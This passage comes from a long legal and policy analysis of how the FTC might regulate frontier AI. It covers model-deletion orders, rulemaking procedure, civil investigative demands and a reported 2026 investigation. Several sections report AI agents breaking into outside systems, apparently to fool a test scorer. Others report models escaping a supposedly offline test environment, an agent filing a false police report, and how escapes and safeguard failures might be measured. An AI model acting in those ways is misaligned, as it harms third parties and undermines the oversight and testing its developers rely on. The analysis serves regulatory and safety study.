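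The FTC first used this remedy prominently in the Cambridge Analytica case. A personality quiz on Facebook told users it would not collect their names or other identifying details, then collected their Facebook IDs and data from their friends' profiles. Cambridge Analytica used the results to target political advertising. In December 2019 the FTC ordered it to destroy the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from them. The company did not contest the case. It had gone bankrupt the year before, so the order had little practical effect on it.

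A 2021 FTC order gave Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, 90 days to delete models it had developed with users' photos or face data. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses.

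The case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW and Kurbo had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. In 2022 the companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms they had developed with the data.

Rite Aid's 2023 settlement went a little further, because the FTC's main complaint was about how the pharmacy chain used facial recognition. Employees had followed some customers whom the system wrongly flagged around the shop, or asked them to leave. Rite Aid had to stop using the technology for security for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell outside companies that had received this material to do the same.

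| Case | Main violation | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceived Facebook users to collect their data | The data and any algorithms that came from them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and deletion | Photos from closed accounts, some face data and the models it had developed with users' data |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data without proper parental consent | The children's data and resulting algorithms |
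| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used facial recognition without reasonable precautions | Images of customers and resulting models |

The FTC has used the remedy several times since Everalbum. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home camera company, agreed to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed. Edmodo, an education company, agreed to a similar requirement for schoolchildren's data that year. In 2024 Avast, a security software company, agreed to delete algorithms that its subsidiary had derived from users' browsing histories. The FTC's 2023 proposal for Meta would have barred the company from training models on minors' data in the first place.

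The FTC has relied mostly on companies' own assurances that they deleted the models. Everalbum had to confirm it in a written statement under penalty of perjury. The risk of prosecution deters executives from lying, but an honest executive may not know about every copy, because engineers make backups, send models to contractors and build new models from old ones. The FTC therefore cannot confirm from a statement that no copy exists, though it can find a forgotten copy if it knows where to look.

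### Why deletion fits frontier risks poorly

Orders to delete models depend on the developer having misused data, but a frontier model is dangerous mainly because of what it can do. Suppose a developer trains a model entirely on licensed books and scientific papers, and the model turns out to be very good at designing pathogens. The usual reason for deletion would not apply, because the developer has not misused anyone's data. Yet the FTC could demand the deletion of a harmless music recommender that another developer had trained on children's private messages.

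The Rite Aid case is the closest the FTC has come to ordering deletion because of the harm a system caused. But the deletion requirement covered customers' images and anything derived from them, not facial recognition software in general.

A developer can also train a replacement for a deleted model. By the time of the settlement, the company behind Ever had renamed itself Paravision and said it had already released a new face-recognition model made without Ever users' data. That was a reasonable outcome for a privacy case, because the product no longer relied on customers' photos. If the problem were a dangerous ability, a replacement with the same ability would defeat the purpose of the deletion order. The developer would still have its staff, computers and knowledge of how to train the model, and the second attempt might cost less than the first.

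An order to delete a model is even less effective after the developer has published its weights. The company could erase its own copies and stop offering downloads, but thousands of people who had already downloaded the model might keep theirs. The company could ask them to delete the files, as Rite Aid had to ask its business partners, but it would not know who most of them were. People who wanted the model for a crime would be among the most likely to ignore the request.

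A deletion order would work best on a model used only inside the company that developed it, because that company may hold every copy. But the FTC would still have to prove unfairness in a case about a product that nobody had bought.

No court has decided whether the FTC can force a company that resists to delete a model. Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself, and the other companies settled. For an order issued through its own tribunal, the FTC could cite a 1946 Supreme Court decision that courts should accept the agency's choice of remedy unless the remedy has "no reasonable relation" to the unlawful practice. Deleting a model is also a specific act, so the order would not be vague in the way LabMD's was. A company could reply that the statute lets the agency order it to cease and desist from a practice, but not to destroy valuable property.

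In federal court, the company would cite *AMG Capital*, which held that Section 13(b) does not authorise disgorgement. The FTC would do well to avoid the term "algorithmic disgorgement" there and argue that deletion prevents future harm. That argument is strongest when a company would keep violating people's privacy by using the model. It is also fairly good when the model is dangerous, but the judge would ask why the FTC could not require a safeguard instead, which might prevent most of the harm and preserve the model's benefits.

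The best argument for deletion orders is that companies may fear them more than a fine. Everalbum paid no penalty, but it had to delete models it had spent years developing. The FTC can also order deletion for a first violation.

Suppose a developer would lose $3 billion if the FTC ordered it to delete its main model: $1 billion to train a replacement and $2 billion in lost sales while customers waited. With a 10% chance of such an order, the expected loss is $300 million, far more than the $20 million a year that proper monitoring cost in the earlier example. But so far the FTC has only made relatively small companies delete their algorithms, or larger companies delete limited parts of their systems. Commissioners and judges might hesitate to destroy a product that millions of people use at work. If the developer thinks the chance is only 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $15 million, and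 it would save money by skipping the monitoring.

The threat of deletion also encourages developers to be careful about how they obtain and use data, rather than about what their models can do. Under the existing cases, a developer that fears deletion has good reason to check its licences, honour its privacy promises and keep children's data out of training, but it could do all of this and still release a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

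## Making rules before harm occurs

An FTC rule binds every company it covers, including companies the agency has never investigated. If a company knowingly breaks the rule, the FTC can seek a fine for the first breach, and it can recover money for victims despite *AMG Capital*, as Kelley Drye's *The FTC's Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking Process* points out. A rule requiring safety tests before a frontier model's release could therefore work without a prior case or victim, but the procedure for making such a rule is the obstacle.

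### The procedure

Most federal agencies make rules by notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, gives the public time to respond, and issues a final rule with an explanation. Congress put the FTC on a slower track in the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, and added steps in 1980 during the fight over children's advertising. A rule on unfair or deceptive practices now has to pass through these stages, most of them in § 57a of the statute, which govinfo publishes:

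1. **Advance notice.** The FTC describes the subject, its aims and possible alternatives, asks for comments, and sends the notice to a committee in each house of Congress.
2. **Proposed rule.** The FTC publishes the exact wording, after giving the two committees 30 days' warning. It must have reason to believe that the unfair or deceptive practice is prevalent, based on its own cease-and-desist orders or on other information that indicates "a widespread pattern".
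3. **Preliminary analysis.** The FTC estimates the benefits and costs of the proposal and of each reasonable alternative.
4. **Informal hearing.** Interested people may present their views to a hearing officer. If important facts are in dispute, they may also be entitled to cross-examine witnesses. The officer then recommends a decision.
5. **Final rule.** The FTC issues a second analysis and explains how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to the economy.
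6. **Court review.** Opponents have 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The court must set the rule aside if substantial evidence in the record does not support it, or if limits on cross-examination kept out facts needed for a fair decision.

The rule must also "define with specificity" the practices it bans, though it may add requirements meant to prevent them. In 1979 the Second Circuit struck down a rule on vocational schools partly because the FTC had listed requirements for the schools and treated any breach of them as an unfair practice, without defining the unfair practices the requirements were meant to prevent.

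### How long it takes

Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, measured how long the FTC took to finish its rules.

| Procedure | Number of rules | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the 1975 Act applied | 10 | 2.94 years |
| Magnuson-Moss, new rules | 7 | 5.57 years |
| Magnuson-Moss, amendments | 9 | 5.26 years |
| Ordinary, with special permission from Congress, 1993–2009 | 12 | 287 days |

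The FTC also spent an average of at least 8.66 years on six proposals that never became rules. After 1980 it began almost no new Magnuson-Moss rules. Lubbers found only one between then and 2015, an offshoot of an older rule on franchises.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the Magnuson-Moss procedure. The FTC made both the first and last groups of rules under ordinary notice and comment, yet the first group took nearly four times as long as the last. For the last group, Congress had already chosen the subject and often settled the main policy questions. Lubbers also measured the time for those twelve rules from the proposed rule, but measured several of the Magnuson-Moss amendments from the earlier advance notice.

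There is another explanation for the failures of the 1970s. A report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that the FTC proposed 16 rules within twelve months, according to a summary by the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The report attributes the failures to unclear theories of what was illegal and a lack of systematic evidence. Both explanations can be true, but the second is more worrying for an AI rule, because even if Congress shortened the procedure, the FTC would still have no record of AI catastrophes to present in court.

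The FTC shortened the process by removing steps it had imposed on itself, but it could not remove any of the six stages above, because they are in the statute. In March 2021 its acting chairwoman, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, announced a new rulemaking group, and that July the commissioners adopted the FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (2021). The revisions dropped a staff report and its 60-day comment period, gave the commissioners control of the hearing's agenda, and ended appeals against the hearing officer's rulings. The majority called the old steps "extraneous and onerous", according to a summary by the advertisers' association ANA (2024). Two commissioners, Wilson and Phillips, dissented, saying the changes reduced transparency and objectivity and would lead to more and worse regulation.

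### Three attempts

The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies shows how fast the procedure can go. The agency published its advance notice in December 2021 and the final rule about 26 months later, in March 2024. It had years of cases to draw on, and people reported losing $1.1 billion to such scams in 2023. Hardly anyone wanted to defend impersonation, so the hearing had no disputed facts to resolve.

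The FTC omitted the clause that mattered most to AI developers from the final rule. That clause would have covered companies that supply the means of impersonation, such as a voice-cloning tool. The agency proposed a new version limited to suppliers that know or have reason to know of the misuse, but had not adopted it when the agency's leadership changed in January 2025.

In August 2022 the FTC began a far more ambitious proceeding, on commercial surveillance. Its advance notice contained 95 questions about how companies collect, use and protect personal data, including some about errors and discrimination in automated decisions. The FTC received thousands of comments but had not proposed a rule by January 2025. It is hard to see how one rule could have defined "with specificity" the unfair practices in so much of the economy.

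The third attempt produced a final rule, but the rule failed in court. In October 2019 the FTC began updating a 1973 rule on subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. The new version, issued in November 2024, required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. In *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Eighth Circuit explained why the rule failed.

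An amendment to an existing rule generally needs the preliminary analysis only if it will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC estimated a smaller effect and skipped the analysis, but the judge who ran the hearing disagreed with that estimate. The FTC thought that 106,000 businesses sold such subscriptions, so the cost would exceed $100 million unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help at the lowest rates. The FTC acknowledged her finding, but issued the final rule and the final analysis without doing the preliminary one.

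In July 2025, six days before companies had to comply, the Eighth Circuit threw out the whole rule. It held that the FTC should have published the missing analysis after the hearing, so that businesses could argue for cheaper alternatives. The FTC had argued that more comments would have changed nothing, because its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The judges thought more comments might have affected the rule, especially as the commissioners had split 3–2. The court did not decide whether the rule was too general or whether the FTC had failed to show that the practices were prevalent. Earlier that year, the Fifth Circuit had thrown out a rule on car dealers because the FTC, relying on a different statute, had not published an advance notice.

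The FTC did not appeal the subscription ruling. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told Congress in May 2025 that the agency protects consumers most by winning cases, not by "spending several years writing a rule", according to Mondaq's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026). But in March 2026 the agency restarted the rulemaking with an advance notice, the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), and issued another on rental housing fees. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) notes that the next step could be a proposed rule or nothing at all. Bode's *click to cancel* (2026) reports that New York City adopted its own cancellation rules that July, without waiting for the FTC.

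Complaints about subscriptions rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026). The FTC still asked the public for more data to show that the problem was prevalent, and it would have much less data to start with for a rule on frontier models.

### A rule requiring safety tests

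Suppose the FTC proposes a rule for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Before releasing such a model, a company would have to test whether the model can help an amateur make a pathogen or break into protected computers, and fix any serious weakness it finds.

The FTC could easily write the advance notice, but the rule itself would be harder to word, because releasing an untested model hurts nobody if the model turns out to be harmless. The FTC would do better to define the unfair practice as releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and to present testing as a way to prevent that practice. Because of the vocational schools case, it would also have to define "dangerous" and "adequate".

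The rule would most likely stall on the statute's requirement that the practice be prevalent. If five of the six companies in a market skip the tests, that is arguably a widespread pattern, even though the market is small and the harm itself is not widespread. But the practice must also be unfair, so the FTC would need to show that releasing models without the tests was likely to injure consumers. The companies would argue that dozens of such releases had not caused an epidemic.

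The tests that companies already run would also make a testing rule harder to justify. If most developers run a test, the FTC could not show that skipping it is prevalent. To require more than the existing tests, the FTC would have to show that releasing a model after only those tests is unfair, which means proving that they miss something likely to cause substantial injury.

The FTC could instead rely on earlier cease-and-desist orders, but it has none against a developer for releasing an inadequately tested model. It might first obtain consent orders against two or three companies. Those should count, because Congress expressly excluded consent orders from a neighbouring provision on fines but not from this one. However, a developer would have another reason to refuse to settle if it knew that its settlement would help the FTC regulate the whole industry.

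A new rule should be less likely to fail over a missing analysis, as the subscription rule did. The U.S. Code's *Rulemaking process* section requires both analyses for every new rule, so the FTC would not have to judge whether the rule meets a threshold. A court may set the rule aside if the agency "failed entirely" to prepare an analysis, but it may not review the quality of the analysis, so a rough estimate of the cost of an epidemic would be enough. In an emergency the FTC may finish the analyses late, but it must still show prevalence and hold a hearing.

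At the hearing, the developers' lawyers would want to cross-examine the FTC's experts on every step between a model's answer and an outbreak. The commissioners can limit the questioning, but a court may later decide they cut off something important. Opponents can ask a court to review the rule either in Washington or in the circuit where they live or have their main place of business. A trade group in Georgia could therefore go to the Eleventh Circuit, which doubted in *LabMD* that "likely" covers a low probability. If petitions arrive in several circuits, a judicial panel may pick one at random, which is how the subscription case reached the Eighth Circuit.

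If the FTC published its advance notice in January 2027, it would finish the rule in March 2029 at the speed of the impersonation rule, or in mid-2032 at Lubbers's average for new rules. Either way, it would have to choose the computing threshold and the list of tests long before companies had to follow them. If it revised them to keep up with changes in AI, opponents could argue that the final rule went beyond the advance notice, as Commissioner Holyoak argued about the subscription rule in her dissent.

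Section 57a also bars the FTC from making rules on the development and use of "standards and certification activities". A rule requiring developers to test their own models is probably outside that bar, but a rule telling outside evaluators how to certify models is more likely to fall within it.

### Major questions and *Loper Bright*

A court could strike down even a rule with a perfect rulemaking record because the decision belongs to Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance.

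A federal judge in Florida applied the doctrine to the FTC in August 2024. The agency had banned most noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival and, by its estimate, bound about 30 million people. The judge blocked the ban for one company. Days later, a court in Texas set it aside nationwide, holding in part that the FTC has no power to make substantive rules about unfair competition. The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025.

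A testing rule would start from a stronger position because Congress has expressly authorised rules on unfair practices. That addresses the Texas court's objection, but perhaps not the Florida judge's. The power to ban unfair practices does not clearly include the power to decide when a new technology may go on sale, and a delay of even a month could cost one developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Opponents would add that Congress has debated AI safety for years without giving this job to the FTC. A court inclined to apply the doctrine would have ample grounds to do so.

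*Loper Bright* further weakens the FTC's position on the meaning of words such as "likely" and "prevalent", because judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Under the decision, however, Congress can still expressly give an agency the authority to define a term. The FTC could reasonably argue that Congress did so when it told the agency to "define" unfair practices. But the FTC cannot use that authority to remove the three conditions in § 45(n), which Congress added later as a limit on the agency.

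### Narrower rules

Narrower rules would be more likely to succeed. For example, the FTC could ban false claims that a model has passed a safety test, though developers could comply by making no claims about safety tests. False claims of this kind are already deceptive, so the rule would only add a fine for the first offence, as the impersonation rule did for impostors.

A rule on reporting incidents would do more. It could require a developer to notify the people affected within three days of learning that its agents had entered someone else's systems. This duty is specific and inexpensive, which weakens the major questions objection. The link to consumer injury is also familiar, because people who know about a break-in can change their passwords. The FTC made a similar rule in 2009, requiring companies that keep personal health records to tell customers about breaches. The rule went from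 proposal to final version in 127 days, according to Lubbers, but Congress had ordered it and exempted it from the Magnuson-Moss procedure.

Without such an order, the FTC would again have to show prevalence, this time of companies concealing incidents from their victims. The Hugging Face case is poor evidence of this because OpenAI says it disclosed its role promptly. Concealed incidents are hard to count, though the FTC's demands for safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic might reveal some.

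A duty to report near misses to the government would be harder to justify, because consumers are not injured when the FTC does not hear about an escape that harmed nobody. But those reports would be the most useful for a later rule on testing, which would need evidence of how often safeguards fail.

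## Technical expertise and investigative powers

Even without a reporting rule, the FTC can compel a developer to hand over its records of escapes and near misses. It is less clear that the agency could tell from those records whether a safeguard was inadequate. An investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which became public in September 2026, is testing both abilities.

### What the FTC can demand

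Section 57b-1 of the U.S. Code lets the FTC send a civil investigative demand to anyone it has "reason to believe" may hold documents, objects or information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. Journalists usually call these demands subpoenas, but ANA points out that the FTC's consumer protection bureau is not allowed to use actual subpoenas.

The FTC can send a demand to someone it does not suspect of wrongdoing. Recipients could include a developer, one of its former engineers, a cloud provider that hosted a test or a business whose network an AI agent entered. The FTC can also serve a demand on someone abroad, but a US court can enforce it only if the court has authority over that person.

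Each demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law applies, and must describe the documents clearly enough for the recipient to identify them. The recipient must swear that it has produced everything the demand covers, and must give any written answers under oath.

Witnesses testify in private before an FTC investigator and a stenographer, and may bring a lawyer. They may refuse to answer only by claiming a legal right or privilege, such as the privilege against self-incrimination. Even then, the government can sometimes compel an answer by granting immunity under federal law.

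These powers are especially useful for internal deployment, where no customer or outside researcher can see what a model is doing.

### How a recipient can resist

A company that objects has 20 days to petition the FTC's commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, or less if the documents are due sooner. An investigator can extend the deadline in writing. While the petition is pending, the company must still comply with any part it has not challenged.

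If the commissioners reject the petition and the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal district court for an order, which the company can appeal. It risks contempt only if it disobeys the court, so a company willing to litigate can delay an investigation at little legal risk. Delay matters more in AI than in most industries, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the FTC gets the records.

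A petition can rely on a constitutional right as well as on defects in the demand. An AI company that had publicly criticised the government might argue, as the Endocrine Society did, that a demand was retaliation. It would need evidence of the FTC's motive.

The FTC can also gather facts for a general study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In January 2024 it used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. It used the power again in October 2026 to ask nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food delivery firms how they set personalised prices, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026). Both sets of orders gave the companies 45 days to respond.

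In a similar study of frontier developers, the FTC could ask how many tests each had run on its agents and in how many an agent had escaped. The answers would give it a rough escape rate, which it now lacks, rather than a list of the escapes that made the news.

### The 2026 investigation

The New York Post revealed the FTC's investigation on 30 September 2026. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that an FTC spokesperson confirmed it the same day but gave no details. The agency had opened it that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

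Most of what the public knows about the scope of the FTC's investigation comes from anonymous sources. In Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, a senior FTC official said that the investigation covered the whole industry and that the Hugging Face attack had made it more urgent. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a senior official as saying that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts. In a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, a person with knowledge of the inquiry said that it would probably examine harm from rogue AI systems, and that the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack.

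On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) relies on one unnamed source for the demands' contents. The source said that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that other organisations would receive demands later. The two companies presumably know more about the FTC's legal theory than the public does, because the demands have to state it.

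OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that, according to an FTC spokesperson, the agency sent demands on 26 October for Anthropic executives to testify. Individuals at other AI companies also received demands, the spokesperson said, without naming the companies. The statute provides only for testimony to the FTC's own investigators, although CBS News had suggested that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress.

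Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors that day. It had warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny.

When Infobae reported on the testimony demands, the FTC had not announced legal action against either company or set a public date for the testimony, and it had not confirmed whether OpenAI's executives had received demands. State governments have moved faster. Eight states sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT on the day the FTC sent its first demands. California's complaint, dated 17 November, cites the Hugging Face attack and seeks civil penalties, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The state's justice department says OpenAI "knowingly tested highly cyber-capable AI models without proper oversight". A California court could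 therefore rule on the safety of internal testing before the FTC decides whether to bring a case.

### METR's position

It is unclear whether the FTC regards METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as a suspect or a witness. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as one of the organisations under investigation. An official cited by Reuters said only that the FTC planned to demand information and testimony from METR and the developers. The statute does not distinguish between suspects and witnesses, so a demand would not show that the agency thinks METR broke the law.

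METR is an obvious source of evidence because both OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to analyse incidents involving their agents. Its staff could explain what they saw at OpenAI and what they had no time to check. The FTC could also ask OpenAI for the material it redacted from the published report.

Treating evaluators this way could give the FTC evidence about one incident but make later ones harder to study. Developers give METR access voluntarily. If they expect its notes to end up with the FTC, they may offer less access next time, and METR's staff may write down less.

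### What happened in 2023

The FTC had investigated OpenAI before. In 2023 it sent the company a 20-page letter asking about its security practices, its handling of personal data and how it developed its models. The FTC does not appear to have announced any result.

That silence does not prove that the inquiry failed, since investigators may have found no violation or learned things that shaped the demands of 2026. But the public learned very little from the inquiry, whereas METR and Redwood published a detailed account of the July attack within weeks. Other developers and the people at risk may learn almost nothing from an FTC investigation that ends without a case.

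### Depending on what companies disclose

The FTC can demand records only once it has some reason to look for them. In ordinary fraud cases, that reason often comes from victims' complaints, but the victims of an AI agent may not know that anything has happened.

In tests run with an outside partner, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had left the test machines online, and three models got into the systems of three organisations. According to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own transcripts. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

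Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked, and the FTC would have had no complaint to follow up. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, but it is a technology company with unusual expertise. A small clinic or town council would be less likely to notice one.

Disclosure can also be slow. Infobae reports that Anthropic revealed in October that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police in July. That month a White House task force, which FTC chairman Ferguson co-chairs, told AI companies to report incidents immediately. The instruction should help, but only with incidents that companies have detected.

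The FTC's demands for information have a similar limit. A company answering the FTC's questions must certify that it has given all the information in its "possession, custody, control, or knowledge". This suggests that the FTC can obtain the results of tests the company has run, but cannot necessarily make it run new ones. A careless developer may therefore have almost no recorded failures to hand over, while one that tests thoroughly will have many. The FTC would have to be careful not to treat a lack of recorded failures as evidence of safety.

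### Proving that a safeguard was inadequate

Some cases would need little technical expertise. If a company advertised that its agents could not reach the internet while its engineers were messaging each other about agents that had done so, a lawyer without technical training could compare the advertisement with the messages and see the contradiction. The reported request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering deception claims of this kind.

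An unfairness case is harder because the FTC must show that the safeguard was poor and that a better one was worth its cost.

| What the FTC must show | What its experts would need to find out | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard often failed | How often users or agents got past it | The company's logs and test results, or new tests on the same model |
| Failure was likely to injure consumers | What an agent or criminal could do afterwards | Logs, victims' systems and earlier incidents |
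| A better safeguard would have prevented the injury | Whether the same attack fails with the new safeguard in place | An experiment that the company may never have run |
| The better safeguard was worth its cost | How much it would delay work or block honest users | Trials and the company's own estimates |

Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests. The FTC's expert tries 100 dangerous requests and gets three harmful answers. If the claim were true and the attempts were independent, three or more failures would happen less than once in 6,000 such tests, so the expert has strong evidence that the claim is false. The developer could reply that she chose unusually clever requests, and the two sides would argue about which requests make a fair sample.

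The expert has shown that the claim is probably wrong, but not that a filter with a failure rate of about 3% is inadequate. Whether it is inadequate depends on how much harm the failures cause and what a better filter would cost, if one exists yet.

Rare failures are harder to measure. If an agent escapes in one test out of 2,000, an expert would need to run the test about 6,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing an escape. She would need the same model and tools and a great deal of computing power, and would have to make sure that the agent did not attack anyone during her tests.

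The FTC could also have trouble obtaining the model. Section 57b-1 covers documents and "tangible things", but Congress did not write it with model weights in mind. A court might decide that a weights file is a document, or that the drive holding it is a tangible thing. The FTC would then have to protect the file from theft, including by foreign governments. It could avoid this by testing the model on the developer's computers, but the statute does not clearly entitle it to do so, and the developer would control the test conditions.

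Investigators also need technical expertise to interpret the records of an incident. According to Infobae, Ferguson said in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems carrying out instructions, not acting on their own. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had apparently attacked Hugging Face to fool the test's scorer. Both descriptions may be accurate, since people had told the agents to do well on a hacking test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. They suggest different safeguards, though. The company should have written better instructions if those were the problem, but it needed stronger isolation and monitoring if the agents chose a harmful way to follow reasonable instructions.

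### Hiring experts for a case

The FTC can hire outside experts for a particular case, as any litigant can, so it does not need every specialist on staff. Its lawyers only need to understand the experts well enough to question witnesses and persuade a judge. The agency became the main federal enforcer of data security in consumer businesses even though it is not a cybersecurity agency.

The data security cases support this argument only up to a point. An expert could criticise Wyndham's passwords or LabMD's file-sharing software by comparing each company's conduct with familiar practice. For frontier AI agents, an expert may have to help develop the standard as well as apply it, and the developer's expert can plausibly propose a different one.

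Independent experts may also be hard to find. Many who know the most about containing frontier agents work for the developers or depend on them for access. METR would be an obvious choice, but the FTC plans to question METR, and a developer's lawyers would use that to challenge its independence.

Time would be another difficulty. METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI tools to read the logs of a single incident. The FTC's experts could take longer than METR and Redwood's six days, but they would have far more material to read if several companies answered 50-page demands at once.

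The FTC would benefit most from technical experts if it hired them before drafting its demands. An investigator who does not know that AI agents can leave messages for one another in a shared file system may never ask for those files. A request for every record of a test would cover them, but the company would have grounds to object that the request was too vague, and the useful files could be hard to find among millions of others.

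## Political control of the FTC, 2023 to 2026

The FTC's policy on AI depends on who runs the agency as well as what its experts can prove. Between 2024 and 2026, the agency imposed an order on Rytr, cancelled it, proposed to treat hidden changes to a model's answers as deceptive, and opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. Congress did not amend the tests for unfairness or deception during that time.

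### Enforcement under Lina Khan

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, often said that there was no "AI exemption" from existing law. Under her, the agency opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023, sued Rite Aid over facial recognition, and announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply on 25 September 2024.

Four of the five cases concerned exaggerated sales claims. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether its work matched a human lawyer's. It agreed to pay $193,000. The other three businesses allegedly promised customers large incomes from online shops that AI would help to run. All five commissioners, including both Republicans, voted for these four cases.

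The fifth case, against Rytr, divided the commissioners because it held the company responsible for what customers might do with its tool. The FTC made the DoNotPay order final in February 2025 under Chairman Andrew Ferguson, but he set aside the order against Rytr. Free Press (2026), a media campaign group, points out that even the agency's 2026 policy proposal cites its earlier cases against companies that marketed AI deceptively.

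### Instructions from the White House

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the dismissal letters cited none of these grounds and said only that the commissioners' service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". The dismissals left two commissioners, both Republicans, on a five-seat commission. The Act allows no more than three members from one party, but it does not require the president to fill the other seats.

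In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review the investigations begun under President Biden and to seek to change or cancel past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commissioners used almost the same phrase when they cancelled Rytr's order that December. Cancelled orders are public, but the FTC often closes investigations without announcing it, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the review of investigations achieved.

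In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws, and an attempt to put one in a defence bill had also failed (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". The agency published its explanation on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. Both commissioners voted for it (FTC, 2026).

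### The proposed statement on suppressed accuracy

The FTC's proposed policy statement applies the ordinary deception test in a new way. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the statement argues that AI companies market their products as tools for solving problems, so customers reasonably expect the best answer the technology can give. On this argument, a company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal misleads them, whatever its motive. The statement also cites one developer's finding that people accept an AI system's output without further checking more than 90% of the time.

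Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the proposal excludes hallucinations, which are false answers caused by a model's technical limits. The proposal would also let a company pursue other goals if it prominently discloses them to users. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and a more surprising goal would require a more visible notice.

Suppose a lender buys a system that scores loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Without telling the lender, the developer adjusts the scores so that different racial groups qualify at similar rates. On the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the lender, even if it made the adjustment because of a state law against biased algorithms. The FTC named Colorado's AI law as an example and argued that federal law overrides such a law wherever the two conflict, even if Congress didn't say so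 explicitly. This is called implied pre-emption, and it usually applies because nobody can obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress intended.

The FTC's exception for disclosure undermines this claim. The developer could satisfy both laws by adjusting the scores as the state requires and prominently telling the lender that it has done so. Steptoe suggests this to its clients. Moriarty adds that Colorado has since replaced the law that the executive order attacked, and that the new version uses existing civil rights laws as the standard for bias.

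The theory could also apply to some safety measures. If a developer trains its model to give subtly wrong instructions for growing a pathogen, so that a would-be attacker wastes months, it has steered the output away from what the user asked for without telling him. An open refusal would mislead nobody. The FTC would be very unlikely to sue over the wrong instructions, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the developer to disclose in general terms that the model may withhold or degrade dangerous help.

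### Objections from three directions

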